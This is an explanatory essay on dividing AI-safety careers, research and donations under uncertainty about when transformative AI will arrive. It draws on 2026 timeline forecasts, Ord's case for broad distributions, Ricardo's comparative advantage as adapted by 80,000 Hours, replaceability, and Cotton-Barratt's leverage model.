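# Comparative advantage and the division of effort when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain

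## The decision, and what is known about the dates

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, which makes planning hard for the people and organisations who want its arrival to go well. Some of their work, such as testing a model that a company is about to release, helps within months, while other work, such as training researchers or founding a field, takes years to help and may come too late. The choice between quick and slow work depends partly on a person's *timelines*, meaning their probability distribution over the arrival date. It also depends on their skills, their career stage and what everyone else is doing, because the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first.

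### Three people and the terms they need

Three people who share the goal could face different choices. An experienced safety researcher could spend the next year testing current models for dangerous behaviour, or start a slower programme to develop a new way of training them. An undergraduate could leave for a junior job now, or finish her degree and go on to graduate school. A donor could give away a million dollars this year, or invest the money and give later. Each would find the choice much easier if they knew the year transformative AI would arrive.

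Nobody can know when transformative AI will arrive, so people have to work with *credences*. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, here usually about an arrival date. To rank options by *expected value*, multiply what each option is worth in each case by the credence in that case, and add up the products. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researcher's testing project would do 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 and 2 units if it arrives later, while the slower programme would do 1 unit and 8 units. With a credence of 20% in arrival by 2030, the expected value of testing is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and that of the slower programme is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6. With a credence of 50%, testing is better, at 6 to 4.5. The options are equal at 40%, so the researcher can choose without knowing the date if he knows whether his credence is above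 or below 40%.

The donor needs to know the *marginal value*, which is the value of the next unit of money or effort. Suppose one organisation did 10 units of good with its first $100,000 and 7 with its second, and would do 5 with a third. Economists call this *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of effort on the same thing adds less than the one before. A newer organisation has no money yet and would do 6 units of good with its first $100,000. The older organisation has the better average, at 8.5 units per grant, but the donor's next grant would do more good at the newer one, 6 units rather than 5.

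For the undergraduate, *direct work* means doing the research, policy work or organising herself. *Earning to give* means taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating part of the salary. If she could earn enough to pay for two researchers as good as she would have been, giving looks better than direct work, unless good researchers are harder to find than money. Her degree is mainly *career capital*, meaning skills, connections and credentials that raise her later impact. Studying takes years she could have spent working, so it is worthwhile only if enough of the more productive years that follow remain before transformative AI arrives.

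### Current forecasts

Forecasters seem to disagree partly because they attach their dates to different events. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a threshold close to the definition above. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, he asks when AI will be capable enough to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), or will have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or will have doubled the global rate of technological progress. Those events could come years apart. Ord accepts the vagueness because he wants a date that planners can use. Many plans need to produce results before that point, and plans that mature afterwards face heavy disruption.

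The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks earlier milestones, including the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone (the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's timelines had shortened slightly again by August, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo expects another milestone, full automation of AI research and development, by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview he gave in late July. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, expects that milestone a couple of years later, according to figures Levin gives in the newsletter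 Multiplier.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Its threshold is demanding: a commercial AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The public forecasting site Metaculus pools the guesses of nearly two thousand people about when a "weakly general" AI system and a more strictly defined "general" one will arrive.

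| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | Middle half: September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | July 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | End of 2028 | |
| Halstead, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
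| Metaculus | October 2026 | "General" AI | November 2030 | Middle half: March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Greenblatt, in Multiplier | 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | March 2031 | 25% by September 2028 |
| Ord, in Forethought | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | Middle 80%: 3 to 100 years |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Human-professional AI, if before 2100 | 2047 | |
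| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Human-professional AI, if before 2100 | 2050 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |

The first and last rows rest on different conditions. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. The panel's dates assume that the threshold is reached before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's views, which is a simplification. The panel also had to predict when most of its members would agree that such a system exists, which may be later than when it first exists.

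Forecasters use different definitions, but they also disagree about how fast AI will progress. The median expert on the panel expected AI to reach 80% reliability in 2030 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder, a much stronger system, two years earlier.

In October, the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general" AI was already in the past. Presumably some forecasters think that a qualifying system exists, and some have not updated their forecasts. For the stricter question, a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of April 2030. The median moved by about seven months over the next twenty months.

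### The argument for broad timelines

Ord argues that a reasonable person facing such a table should hold a wide distribution over arrival dates instead of asking which row is right. His argument has three premises.

The first is that informed people continue to disagree. Ord gives examples from 2025. In January of that year, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Nearly everyone has changed their estimates, so stubbornness is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of human-level AI for thirty years, and that many of the people who held them now say ten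 or twenty.

The second premise is that nobody in this dispute can assume the others are wrong. Anyone who gives a narrow range of arrival dates is treating it as very unlikely that an equally well-informed person sees the matter more clearly, but between equals that happens about half the time. The disputants also come from different fields, whose evidence and rules of thumb no single person is well placed to judge.

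The third premise is that many of the people who disagree about the date hold wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a probability distribution for when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's estimate has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. In Epoch AI's collection of leading estimates from the same year, every range from the 10% point to the 90% point is at least fifty years wide. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 found aggregate ranges running from years to centuries.

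The obvious objection to the second premise is that some forecasters have better records or better evidence than others, and a reader who can tell which ones should follow them instead of averaging everyone's forecasts.

Some forecasters have better records than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* cites work by Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus scores forecasters against one another on a common metric, and that its professional forecasters come out well ahead of the crowd. But these records cover questions that resolve soon and often. No one has a record on the arrival of transformative AI, and the closest evidence, from short-run forecasts of AI progress, is contradictory.

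Kokotajlo's group has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described the path to superintelligence month by month, and by the group's own grading in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reality has moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The institute's panel has predicted progress that was too slow. Asked how long a software task AI would manage with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, experts gave a median of 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR posted 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of a year's expected progress had appeared in under three weeks. A reader who goes by these track records would trust neither the earliest dates nor the latest ones, but couldn't tell from them which group forecasts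 better. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews the wider field and similarly finds that the groups of experts have different weaknesses and that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable.

Better evidence is a more promising basis for the reply. Someone inside a leading company sees systems that outsiders do not. Amodei has unusually good access, and in February 2025 he wrote that such AI would "almost certainly" come no later than 2030, a narrow view that is awkward for Ord. But he also runs a company whose investors are paying for that prospect, so a reader has to discount for it somehow. Shared evidence also produces less agreement than one would expect. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland share a model and a body of evidence, though each chooses his own parameters for the model. When a reader of the August update remarked that their medians for AI as good as top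 human experts had not converged, the team replied that this was "somewhat concerning" and that they should discuss it more among themselves.

Even if the reply succeeds and one forecaster deserves most of the trust, the centre of a reader's distribution can move a long way while the distribution stays wide. In the distribution Ord reports, Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030. Ord gives about 20% to arrival within five years, which is nearly the same date, though their thresholds differ a little. A reader who trusts the two equally gets 35%, one who trusts Kokotajlo nine times as much gets 47%, and one who trusts Kokotajlo completely gets 50%. That still leaves an even chance of arrival after 2030, with a tail that runs past 2050. The reader's distribution would be narrow only if the best forecaster's were, and apart from Amodei, most well-known forecasters do not have narrow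 distributions. The argument therefore depends more on the third premise than Ord's emphasis on disagreement suggests.

Two broad distributions over the arrival date can still lead to different decisions. The safety researcher's break-even point was a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The testing project is the better choice at Kokotajlo's estimate of 50%, and the slower programme is better at Ord's 20%, though Ord considers both distributions broad.

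### Why a single date makes a bad plan

Ord reports Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but only 27% of the probability falls by then, because the distribution rises steeply and then declines slowly over decades. The median is 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Both 2028 and 2030 are fair summaries of this distribution, but neither helps the undergraduate much.

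An example in Levin's Multiplier post shows how badly planning around a single arrival date can mislead. Someone could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027, or take a master's degree first and start in January 2029. The degree makes each year of work 40% more productive until the end of 2036 and has no effect after that. Only work done before transformative AI arrives counts. If it arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because seven ordinary years of work match five years worth 1.4 each.

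We can now use Kokotajlo's probabilities, which Ord divides by US presidential term, and assume that arrival comes midway through the remaining part of the term.

| Arrival | Probability | Value without the degree | Value with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% | 1 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 4 | 2.8 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 8 | 8.4 |
| Later | 24% | 10 | 11.2 |
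| Expected value | | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The degree scores about 7% lower than the alternative. A student who planned on the peak, the end of 2028, would have scored the degree 0 against 2. One who planned on the median, the end of 2030, would have scored it 2.8 against 4, a loss of 30%. Both would have greatly overstated the loss. A scholarship or an unusually good supervisor could make up for a 7% gap, but a student who believes she is giving up 30% will not apply. Under Ord's own distribution, the degree scores higher, by about 8.1 to 7.7, using rough values read off the points he gives (10% within three years, about 20% within five, half by 2038). All of these comparisons assume that a year of work is equally valuable whenever transformative AI arrives, which Levin goes on to dispute.

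Governments have their own ways of reducing the distribution of possible dates to a single one. Ord worries that a minister who hears that experts are unsure will conclude that any credible date will do and pick the convenient one. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because experts also find it credible that it won't. Governments may also be tempted to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably will not happen until the events are already under way, by which time only the crudest responses remain.

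The public can also misread a named year. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, and by Ord's account 2027 had become an illustration of an early arrival. Many outlets reported it as a prediction anyway. When the group published later dates, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which makes a shift in a probability distribution sound like a delay to a scheduled event. Ord expects a worse reaction once 2027 has passed without incident, since most people take a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

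Ord suspects that the same habit causes some of the disagreement over timelines, with one side stressing that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true under his own distribution. Someone who holds that distribution can plan for the early case, as he urges governments to do, without giving up every project that needs five years to produce results.

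## Comparative advantage among people who share a goal

The safety researcher's break-even point of 40% did not account for his colleagues. If twenty people already test current models and nobody is working on new ways to train them, the slower programme may be better even at a credence of 60%, because a twenty-first tester would add little. He needs to know what others are able and willing to do before he chooses. Economists worked out much of the method two centuries ago for trading countries, but it needs some changes to fit people who share a goal and do not pay one another.

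### Ricardo's principle

David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), explained why a country might import goods that it could make with less labour than the seller. In his example, England needs 100 men working for a year to make one lot of cloth and 120 to make one lot of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes one lot of each, England employs 220 men and Portugal 170, and together they make two lots of each. If England instead puts all its men into cloth and Portugal puts all its men into wine, they make 2.2 lots of cloth and 2.125 of wine, which is more of both, even though England is worse than Portugal at making cloth.

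The gain comes from a difference in *opportunity cost*, meaning what a producer gives up to make something. England gives up 1.2 lots of cloth to make one lot of wine, because the 120 men who make the wine could have made that much cloth instead. Portugal gives up about 0.9 lots. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* gives the usual modern definition, which is that one producer has a comparative advantage over another in a good if it can make the good at a lower opportunity cost. Portugal therefore has a comparative advantage in wine and England in cloth.

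Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two workers in a footnote. One man is better than the other at making both hats and shoes, by 20% for hats and 33% for shoes. Both men gain if the better worker makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. This *ratio test* divides the better worker's output by the other's in each job and assigns him the job with the higher ratio, so it doesn't require deciding how many hats a pair of shoes is worth.

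Ricardo thought comparative advantage applied to countries because workers and capital seldom cross borders. He wrote that if they moved freely, investors and consumers would gain from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. Talent cannot move from one person to another, so the principle applies to individuals at least as well as to countries.

### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers with a large social impact, published *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* in 2018. The article adapts Ricardo's idea to people who want to do as much good as possible between them. In its main example, two people, Carlie and Dave, can each work in research or in outreach. The example measures their output in units of impact.

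| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Suppose first that returns are constant, so each person adds the same amount whatever the other does. Each can then choose independently, and both should do outreach, for a total of 11.

Now suppose that a second person in the same role adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 7 + 1 = 8. If they swap, it is 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better at research than he is.

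In 80,000 Hours' terms, Dave's *single-player advantage* is outreach, the role in which he would do the most good if nobody else adjusted to his choice. His *comparative advantage* is research, the role he should take when he and Carlie choose their roles together.

*Personal fit* is how productive a person would be in a role compared with others likely to take it. *Relative fit* compares the person only with other members of the community. If Carlie is the only other candidate, Dave is half as productive as she is in research and 57% as productive in outreach. Outreach is therefore both his better fit and his single-player advantage, but he should still do research.

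### Ratios and differences

The one-place example depends on a *difference test*. Carlie would lose 7 − 2 = 5 units by moving from outreach to research, and Dave would lose 4 − 1 = 3. Somebody has to do research, so it should be Dave, who would lose less.

Ricardo's test gives the opposite answer. Carlie produces 7/2 = 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research she gives up, and Dave produces 4/1 = 4. Dave has the lower opportunity cost in outreach, so outreach is his comparative advantage in Ricardo's sense. By the same reasoning as in the hatter and shoemaker example, Carlie should do the research, because she is twice as good as Dave at research and only 1.75 times as good at outreach.

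The ratio test also gives the right answer if research and outreach multiply each other's value, as they might if each is useless without the other. The total is then 2 × 4 = 8 with Carlie in research, compared with 7 × 1 = 7 with Dave in research.

| In research | In outreach | Constant returns | One place per role | Research × outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Carlie and Dave | 11 | 7 at most | 0 |
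| Dave | Carlie | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Carlie | Dave | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Carlie and Dave | Nobody | 3 | 2 at most | 0 |

The appendix to the 80,000 Hours article tries several formulas for combining research and outreach, including the product, and concludes that Dave should do research under the product too. But it also lowers Dave's outreach score from 4 to 3 without comment. At 3, his ratio falls below Carlie's 3.5, so the two tests agree, and the product is 7 × 1 = 7 if Dave does research and 2 × 3 = 6 if he does outreach. With the original score of 4, the product if he does outreach is 8, so the appendix's conclusion about the product is false.

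The right test depends on what is scarce. The difference test applies when there are a fixed number of positions, each needs one person full time, and the total value is the sum of the value produced in each. A small organisation that needs one research director and one head of outreach is an example. The ratio test applies when the community needs a certain quantity of work and it does not matter who does it. Suppose it needs one unit of research and then as much outreach as possible. If Dave does the research, it takes all his time, and Carlie produces 7 units of outreach. If Carlie does the research, it takes half her time. She produces 3.5 units of outreach in the other half and Dave produces 4, for a total of 7.5.

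Trade economists distinguish between these cases. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013) separates matching models, in which both workers and places are limited, from sorting models, in which one side is unlimited. The notes also cite a 1961 result by the economist Ronald Jones that, in Ricardo's trade model, the efficient assignment of countries to goods maximises the product of their productivities. If Carlie and Dave were countries, Carlie would therefore do the research.

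The difference test also requires more information than the ratio test. It works only if everyone measures research and outreach in the same unit, and its result can change with the exchange rate between them. If a unit of outreach were worth less than a third of a unit of research, Carlie should take the research place even when there is only one place per role. The ratio test gives the same ranking at any exchange rate.

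80,000 Hours has given advice of both kinds. Its *The value of coordination* (2016) told readers to compare both their earning power and their potential in direct work with those of other community members, and to pursue whichever they were relatively better at. If Dave applied this ratio test to the two single places, he would choose outreach, and the pair would end up with 6 units instead of 8.

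### Earning to give

The ratio test works better for the choice between direct work and earning to give, because the community can pool money and spend it on anyone. 80,000 Hours gives an example with 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, using new numbers, in which each direct worker costs $2 to employ.

| Type of person | Value in direct work | Donation if earning to give |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
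| Dave | 1 | $2 |

The 60 people produce the most when the Daves earn and the Carlies do direct work, even though the Carlies are better earners. The 30 Daves donate $60, which is enough to employ all 30 Carlies, who produce 30 × 3 = 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, they donate $80, which pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves to do direct work, but this produces only 10 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 60 units.

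Adding up what each direct worker costs the community shows why. A Carlie who leaves her job to do direct work costs $6, the $4 she stops giving plus the $2 she now needs, and produces 3 units, which is $2 per unit. A Dave costs $4 for a single unit. The difference test gives −1 for both (3 − 4 and 1 − 2), but this tie is meaningless because the test subtracts dollars from units of impact.

An employer can sometimes supply the missing exchange rate. 80,000 Hours suggests that an applicant ask how large a yearly donation would make the organisation indifferent between having the money and hiring her. Suppose the answer is $200,000 for her and $150,000 for the next-best candidate, and that she could donate $80,000 a year if she earned to give. Her $50,000 advantage in the job is less than the $80,000 she would give up, but hiring her also leaves the other candidate free to donate. If he would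 donate $100,000 a year, hiring her is worth $200,000 + $100,000 = $300,000 and hiring him is worth $150,000 + $80,000 = $230,000, so she should take the job. If he would donate $20,000, hiring her is worth $220,000, which is less than $230,000, so she should earn to give. Because her best choice depends on what he would do, 80,000 Hours also recommends asking about the other candidates' plans.

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. Todd adds that earning to give might still have been his single-player advantage.

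### When comparative advantage matters

A person's comparative advantage and single-player advantage usually lie in the same role. 80,000 Hours expects them to differ under three conditions, which concern the work, the people available and how those people respond to one another.

Dividing work by comparative advantage requires either diminishing returns or *complementarity*, meaning that two kinds of work each become more valuable when there is more of the other. Events and marketing are complementary, because marketing brings people to events and is useless without an event to advertise. If research and outreach multiply each other, 50% more of both multiplies the total by 2.25, while doubling the research alone only doubles it. With increasing returns and no complementarity, people should all do the same activity. If the value of each activity is the square of the total effort that goes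 into it, Carlie and Dave produce 121 units when both do outreach and at most 50 when they split up.

There must also be a mismatch between the skills people have and the skills the community needs. Suppose a community of 100 people needs 50 researchers and 50 operations staff, who handle things like finance, hiring and offices. If half the members suit each role, everyone can do what they are best at. If 70 suit research and 30 suit operations, 20 of those suited to research may have to work in operations instead, ideally the ones who lose least by switching. People may have to take a role they are worse at even if they all have the same skills. Two people who would each produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach should still split up if there is one place in each role, for a total of 9 instead of 7, and it makes no difference who takes which.

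In 2018, 80,000 Hours thought that effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good, had plenty of philosophers, mathematicians and software engineers but too few operations staff. That judgement covered only one community and may be out of date, so a person choosing a career today would need to check which skills are scarce.

Finally, the others must show some *responsiveness*, meaning they change what they do in reaction to one person's choice. Suppose there is again one place in each role, and Dave is in outreach and will not leave. Outreach is Carlie's comparative advantage, but she would add nothing as a second outreach worker and 2 units as a researcher, so she should do research. The total is then 6. Swapping roles would raise it to 8, but Carlie can't do that alone.

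Carlie may not know whether Dave will switch to research. If she chooses outreach, the total will be 8 if he switches and 4 if he doesn't. If she chooses research, the total will be 6 either way. She should choose outreach only if she thinks he is more likely than not to switch.

Dave's stubbornness matters much less if he is only applying for the outreach job. An employer who can see that Carlie is better at it will hire her, and Carlie and Dave's total output will be 7 units even if he then does nothing. If she did research and left the job to him, the total would be only 6. The advice to give way to Dave therefore holds only if he already has the job or the employer can't tell which of them is better.

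In a market, a shortage of some skill raises the pay for it, which draws people to it. Charities and research groups have only weak signals of that kind. According to 80,000 Hours, people there must instead hear what the community needs, be willing to act on it, and roughly agree about what is best. People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive will often disagree about which jobs are urgent, and so respond less to each other's choices.

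Most real communities are less responsive than Carlie's ideal partner but more responsive than the immovable Dave. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, first published in 2018 and later updated, recommends giving relative fit more weight when the community is more responsive and when a person knows more about the other members. The earlier article starts from single-player advantage and adjusts it as evidence comes in. It also gives a formula, described as very rough, that adds career capital to the role's potential impact and multiplies the result by the sum of personal fit and relative fit. The formula gives the two kinds of fit equal weight, so it can only suit a moderately responsive community, since relative fit should have no weight where nobody responds.

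### Mistakes in judging comparative advantage

A person's comparative advantage need not be what they are best at, or what they do better than anyone else, though people often think it is. Carlie is better than Dave at both jobs, but each of them has a comparative advantage in one. Being the best at something also doesn't mean the community needs more of it.

80,000 Hours often meets people who make a version of this mistake by concluding that they should earn to give because they have high salaries. A salary that is high compared with the public's may be ordinary among the people who might fund the same work. In 2018 the organisation knew of people in direct work who could have donated more than $500,000 a year. A software engineer who would be only average at operations might still be the right person for an operations job if the other candidate could donate far more than the engineer by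 working in finance.

A person's comparative advantage also depends on the comparison group. Effective Altruism Concepts describes a talented programmer with some ability as a manager. Her comparative advantage is programming when she is compared with most of the world, but it may be management when she is compared with the other programmers at her company.

Most people find it easiest to compare themselves with their friends, who are a poor sample because they tend to be alike. Someone whose friends are all excellent writers may decide that writing is not her comparative advantage, even if few others in the community write as well as she does. The comparison should be with everyone who might take the roles in question. 80,000 Hours recommends using surveys of the community's skills and needs instead of impressions.

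That group also includes people who have not joined yet. A skill that is scarce today may be common in five years, in which case someone who spends those years learning it will arrive too late to fill the gap. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population, which is a reason to learn skills that are rare everywhere. Its example is knowledge of biological risks.

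### Replaceability

If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had not taken the job, another surgeon would have performed most of them, so she saved fewer than 100 lives by taking it. The EA Forum defines a person's *replaceability* by how much the impact of a job would change if the next most likely candidate had it. William MacAskill (2014) argued that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration among others, so replaceability can matter even to people who do not judge actions only by their consequences.

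The simplest way to allow for replaceability is to subtract what the replacement would have achieved. This estimate can be badly wrong because it ignores what the replacement does instead. If Amy takes a job that Bob would otherwise have had, Bob takes another job, which frees the person who would have had that one, and so on. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) calls this the Iteration Effect.

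Suppose there are three jobs. Without Amy, Bob takes the first, Chloe takes the second, and the third stays empty. If Amy takes the first job, Bob moves to the second and Chloe to the third.

| Job | Without Amy | With Amy in the first job |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bob, 9 units | Amy, 10 units |
| Second | Chloe, 5 units | Bob, 6 units |
| Third | Nobody, 0 units | Chloe, 4 units |
| Total | 14 | 20 |

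Amy adds 6 units by taking the job. Subtracting Bob's 9 from her own 10 gives only 1, because it leaves out the value of freeing Bob for other work. 80,000 Hours gives a formula that includes this: the value of the job, minus the value that would have come about anyway, plus the value of the people or money set free. Here that is 10 − 9 + 5, where the 5 is the 1 unit by which Bob improves the second job plus the 4 that Chloe adds in the third.

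The mistake can lead Amy to the wrong job. Suppose she could do 4.5 units of good in the third job, which nobody else would take. If she took it, the total would be 9 + 5 + 4.5 = 18.5, compared with 20 if she took the first job. Yet the third job looks much better by simple subtraction, which gives 4.5 units for the third job and only 1 for the first. Comparing totals also shows why an important job does not guarantee an important contribution. If everyone were equally good at every job, Amy would add only the value of the last job in the chain, however valuable the first one was.

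Simple subtraction is correct if Bob loses the job and leaves the field, while Chloe stays where she is. Amy then adds 1 unit in the first job and should take the third. Counting the whole chain therefore makes sense only if the displaced people share Amy's goal and have something useful to do next.

A series of job changes that began with hiring at 80,000 Hours shows how hard it is to predict the effects of turning down a job. According to 80,000 Hours, several candidates for a research job did not join because they worried that they would be replaceable. Rob Wiblin took the job, and was probably better at it than they would have been, but he had to leave his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague took over that post half-time, which reduced his time at the Global Priorities Project, and the project then had to look for a new director. The candidates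 were right to stay away if the only consideration was who would do the research job best, but any of them could have spared two organisations a disruptive change of leadership by taking it.

No applicant could have foreseen all that, and 80,000 Hours does not expect anyone to try. It recommends looking for one's comparative advantage in the community, with personal fit as a first approximation. A year earlier, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it had already moved away from replaceability. It pointed out that someone with a good personal fit is probably not very replaceable, and warned that showing a job has little impact because of replaceability requires a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors.

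Donors can make the same mistake. A donor who wants to fund only what nobody else would fund has a reason to wait to see whether others will. If they all wait, the charity's managers spend months raising money that several people were willing to provide. A donor who fills the gap at once frees the others to give elsewhere, which is nearly as good if they have similar aims and reasonable judgement. 80,000 Hours suggests that donors who agree on a charity instead share the cost in proportion to their total giving that year.

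### Large fields

80,000 Hours is unsure how much of this applies to large populations. When thousands of people already work on something, one more barely changes what the next would add, so each person faces almost constant returns. Carlie and Dave did not need to coordinate when returns were constant.

A formula in the article's appendix illustrates the effect. It defines total value as the square root of all the research plus the square root of all the outreach, so both activities have diminishing returns. If Carlie and Dave are the only two workers, the total value is 3.65 when Dave does research and Carlie does outreach, and 3.32 when both do outreach, so they should split up. If other people have already produced 100 units of each, the total value is 20.39 when they split up and 20.54 when both do outreach, so both should follow their single-player advantage.

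The objection is sound for one or two people, but it does not cover many people moving at once. If hundreds of people go into outreach, further outreach becomes less valuable, until the next person should choose research. Under the square-root formula, someone like Carlie should choose research once the field has 12.25 times as much outreach as research, and someone like Dave once it has 16 times as much (the squares of their ratios, 3.5 and 4). So in a large field the Carlies should move into research before the Daves do, which is Ricardo's answer and the reverse of what the pair should do when each role has one place.

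People in a large field can also overreact to the same information. If a survey reports a shortage of ten operations staff and sixty people retrain, each may have reasoned correctly that one more person would hardly affect the shortage. They would have done better to find out how many others were responding to the survey.

Even large fields consist of small organisations. In a field of several thousand people, each additional researcher may add almost as much as the one before, but a group of five still needs only one director. The number of places is fixed, so if two members could do that job, the group should compare what each would give up by taking it.

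## Leverage: how much effort matters under each arrival date

One more person adds less to a large field than to a small one, and the size of the safety field when transformative AI arrives depends on the arrival date. If it arrives in 2028, the people working on safety today will have done most of the work, but if it arrives in 2045, today's work will be a small part of the total because people who have not yet joined will have done most of it.

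*Leverage* is how much good a unit of effort does if a given arrival date turns out to be correct, regardless of how likely that date is. The safety researcher's testing project is worth 10 units of good under early arrival and 2 under late arrival, so it has five times as much leverage under early arrival. Even if the researcher's credence in early arrival is only 20%, that case accounts for more than half of the project's expected value (2 of 3.6 units). A person can therefore think early arrival is unlikely and still be right to plan mainly for it.

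Kokotajlo (posting as kokotajlod, 2020) asked other researchers in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* whether there were general reasons, apart from probability, to favour plans for early or late arrival. He suggested that if little time remains, fewer people will get to work on AI safety, so each person's work may be worth more. This is the *neglectedness* argument for early-arrival work, which is valuable mainly if transformative AI arrives soon.

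### A model of direct work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned the neglectedness argument into a formula. He compared a little extra work on two versions of the safety problem. In version S (soon), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in version L (later), it arrives in 20 to 70 years.

The formula assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt put building an economical fusion reactor and producing a superintelligent machine in the same class of problems. Suppose making AI safe will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. Then 1,000 researcher-years give a one-in-three chance of success and 10,000 give two in three. The chance rises with the logarithm of the total effort. One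 more researcher-year adds about 0.014 percentage points when the total is 1,000, and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000. In general, the marginal value of work is inversely proportional to the total effort people will have put in by the time they need the solution.

Cotton-Barratt multiplies this marginal value by the probability of facing each version of the problem, and adjusts for how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives. The value of early-arrival work relative to late-arrival work is then

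v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is probability, n is relevance and r is total effort by the time of arrival. The relevance term allows for nearsightedness. People have a better idea of what will help with AI that arrives in ten years than with AI that arrives in fifty, so less of their work on the nearer problem will turn out to be useless. The effort term is upside down because more total effort makes each unit worth less.

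To fill in the formula, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues. The last row is for a second model.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and later arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work to each | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total effort by the time of arrival | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
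| h(L)/h(S) | Effort up to the present | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

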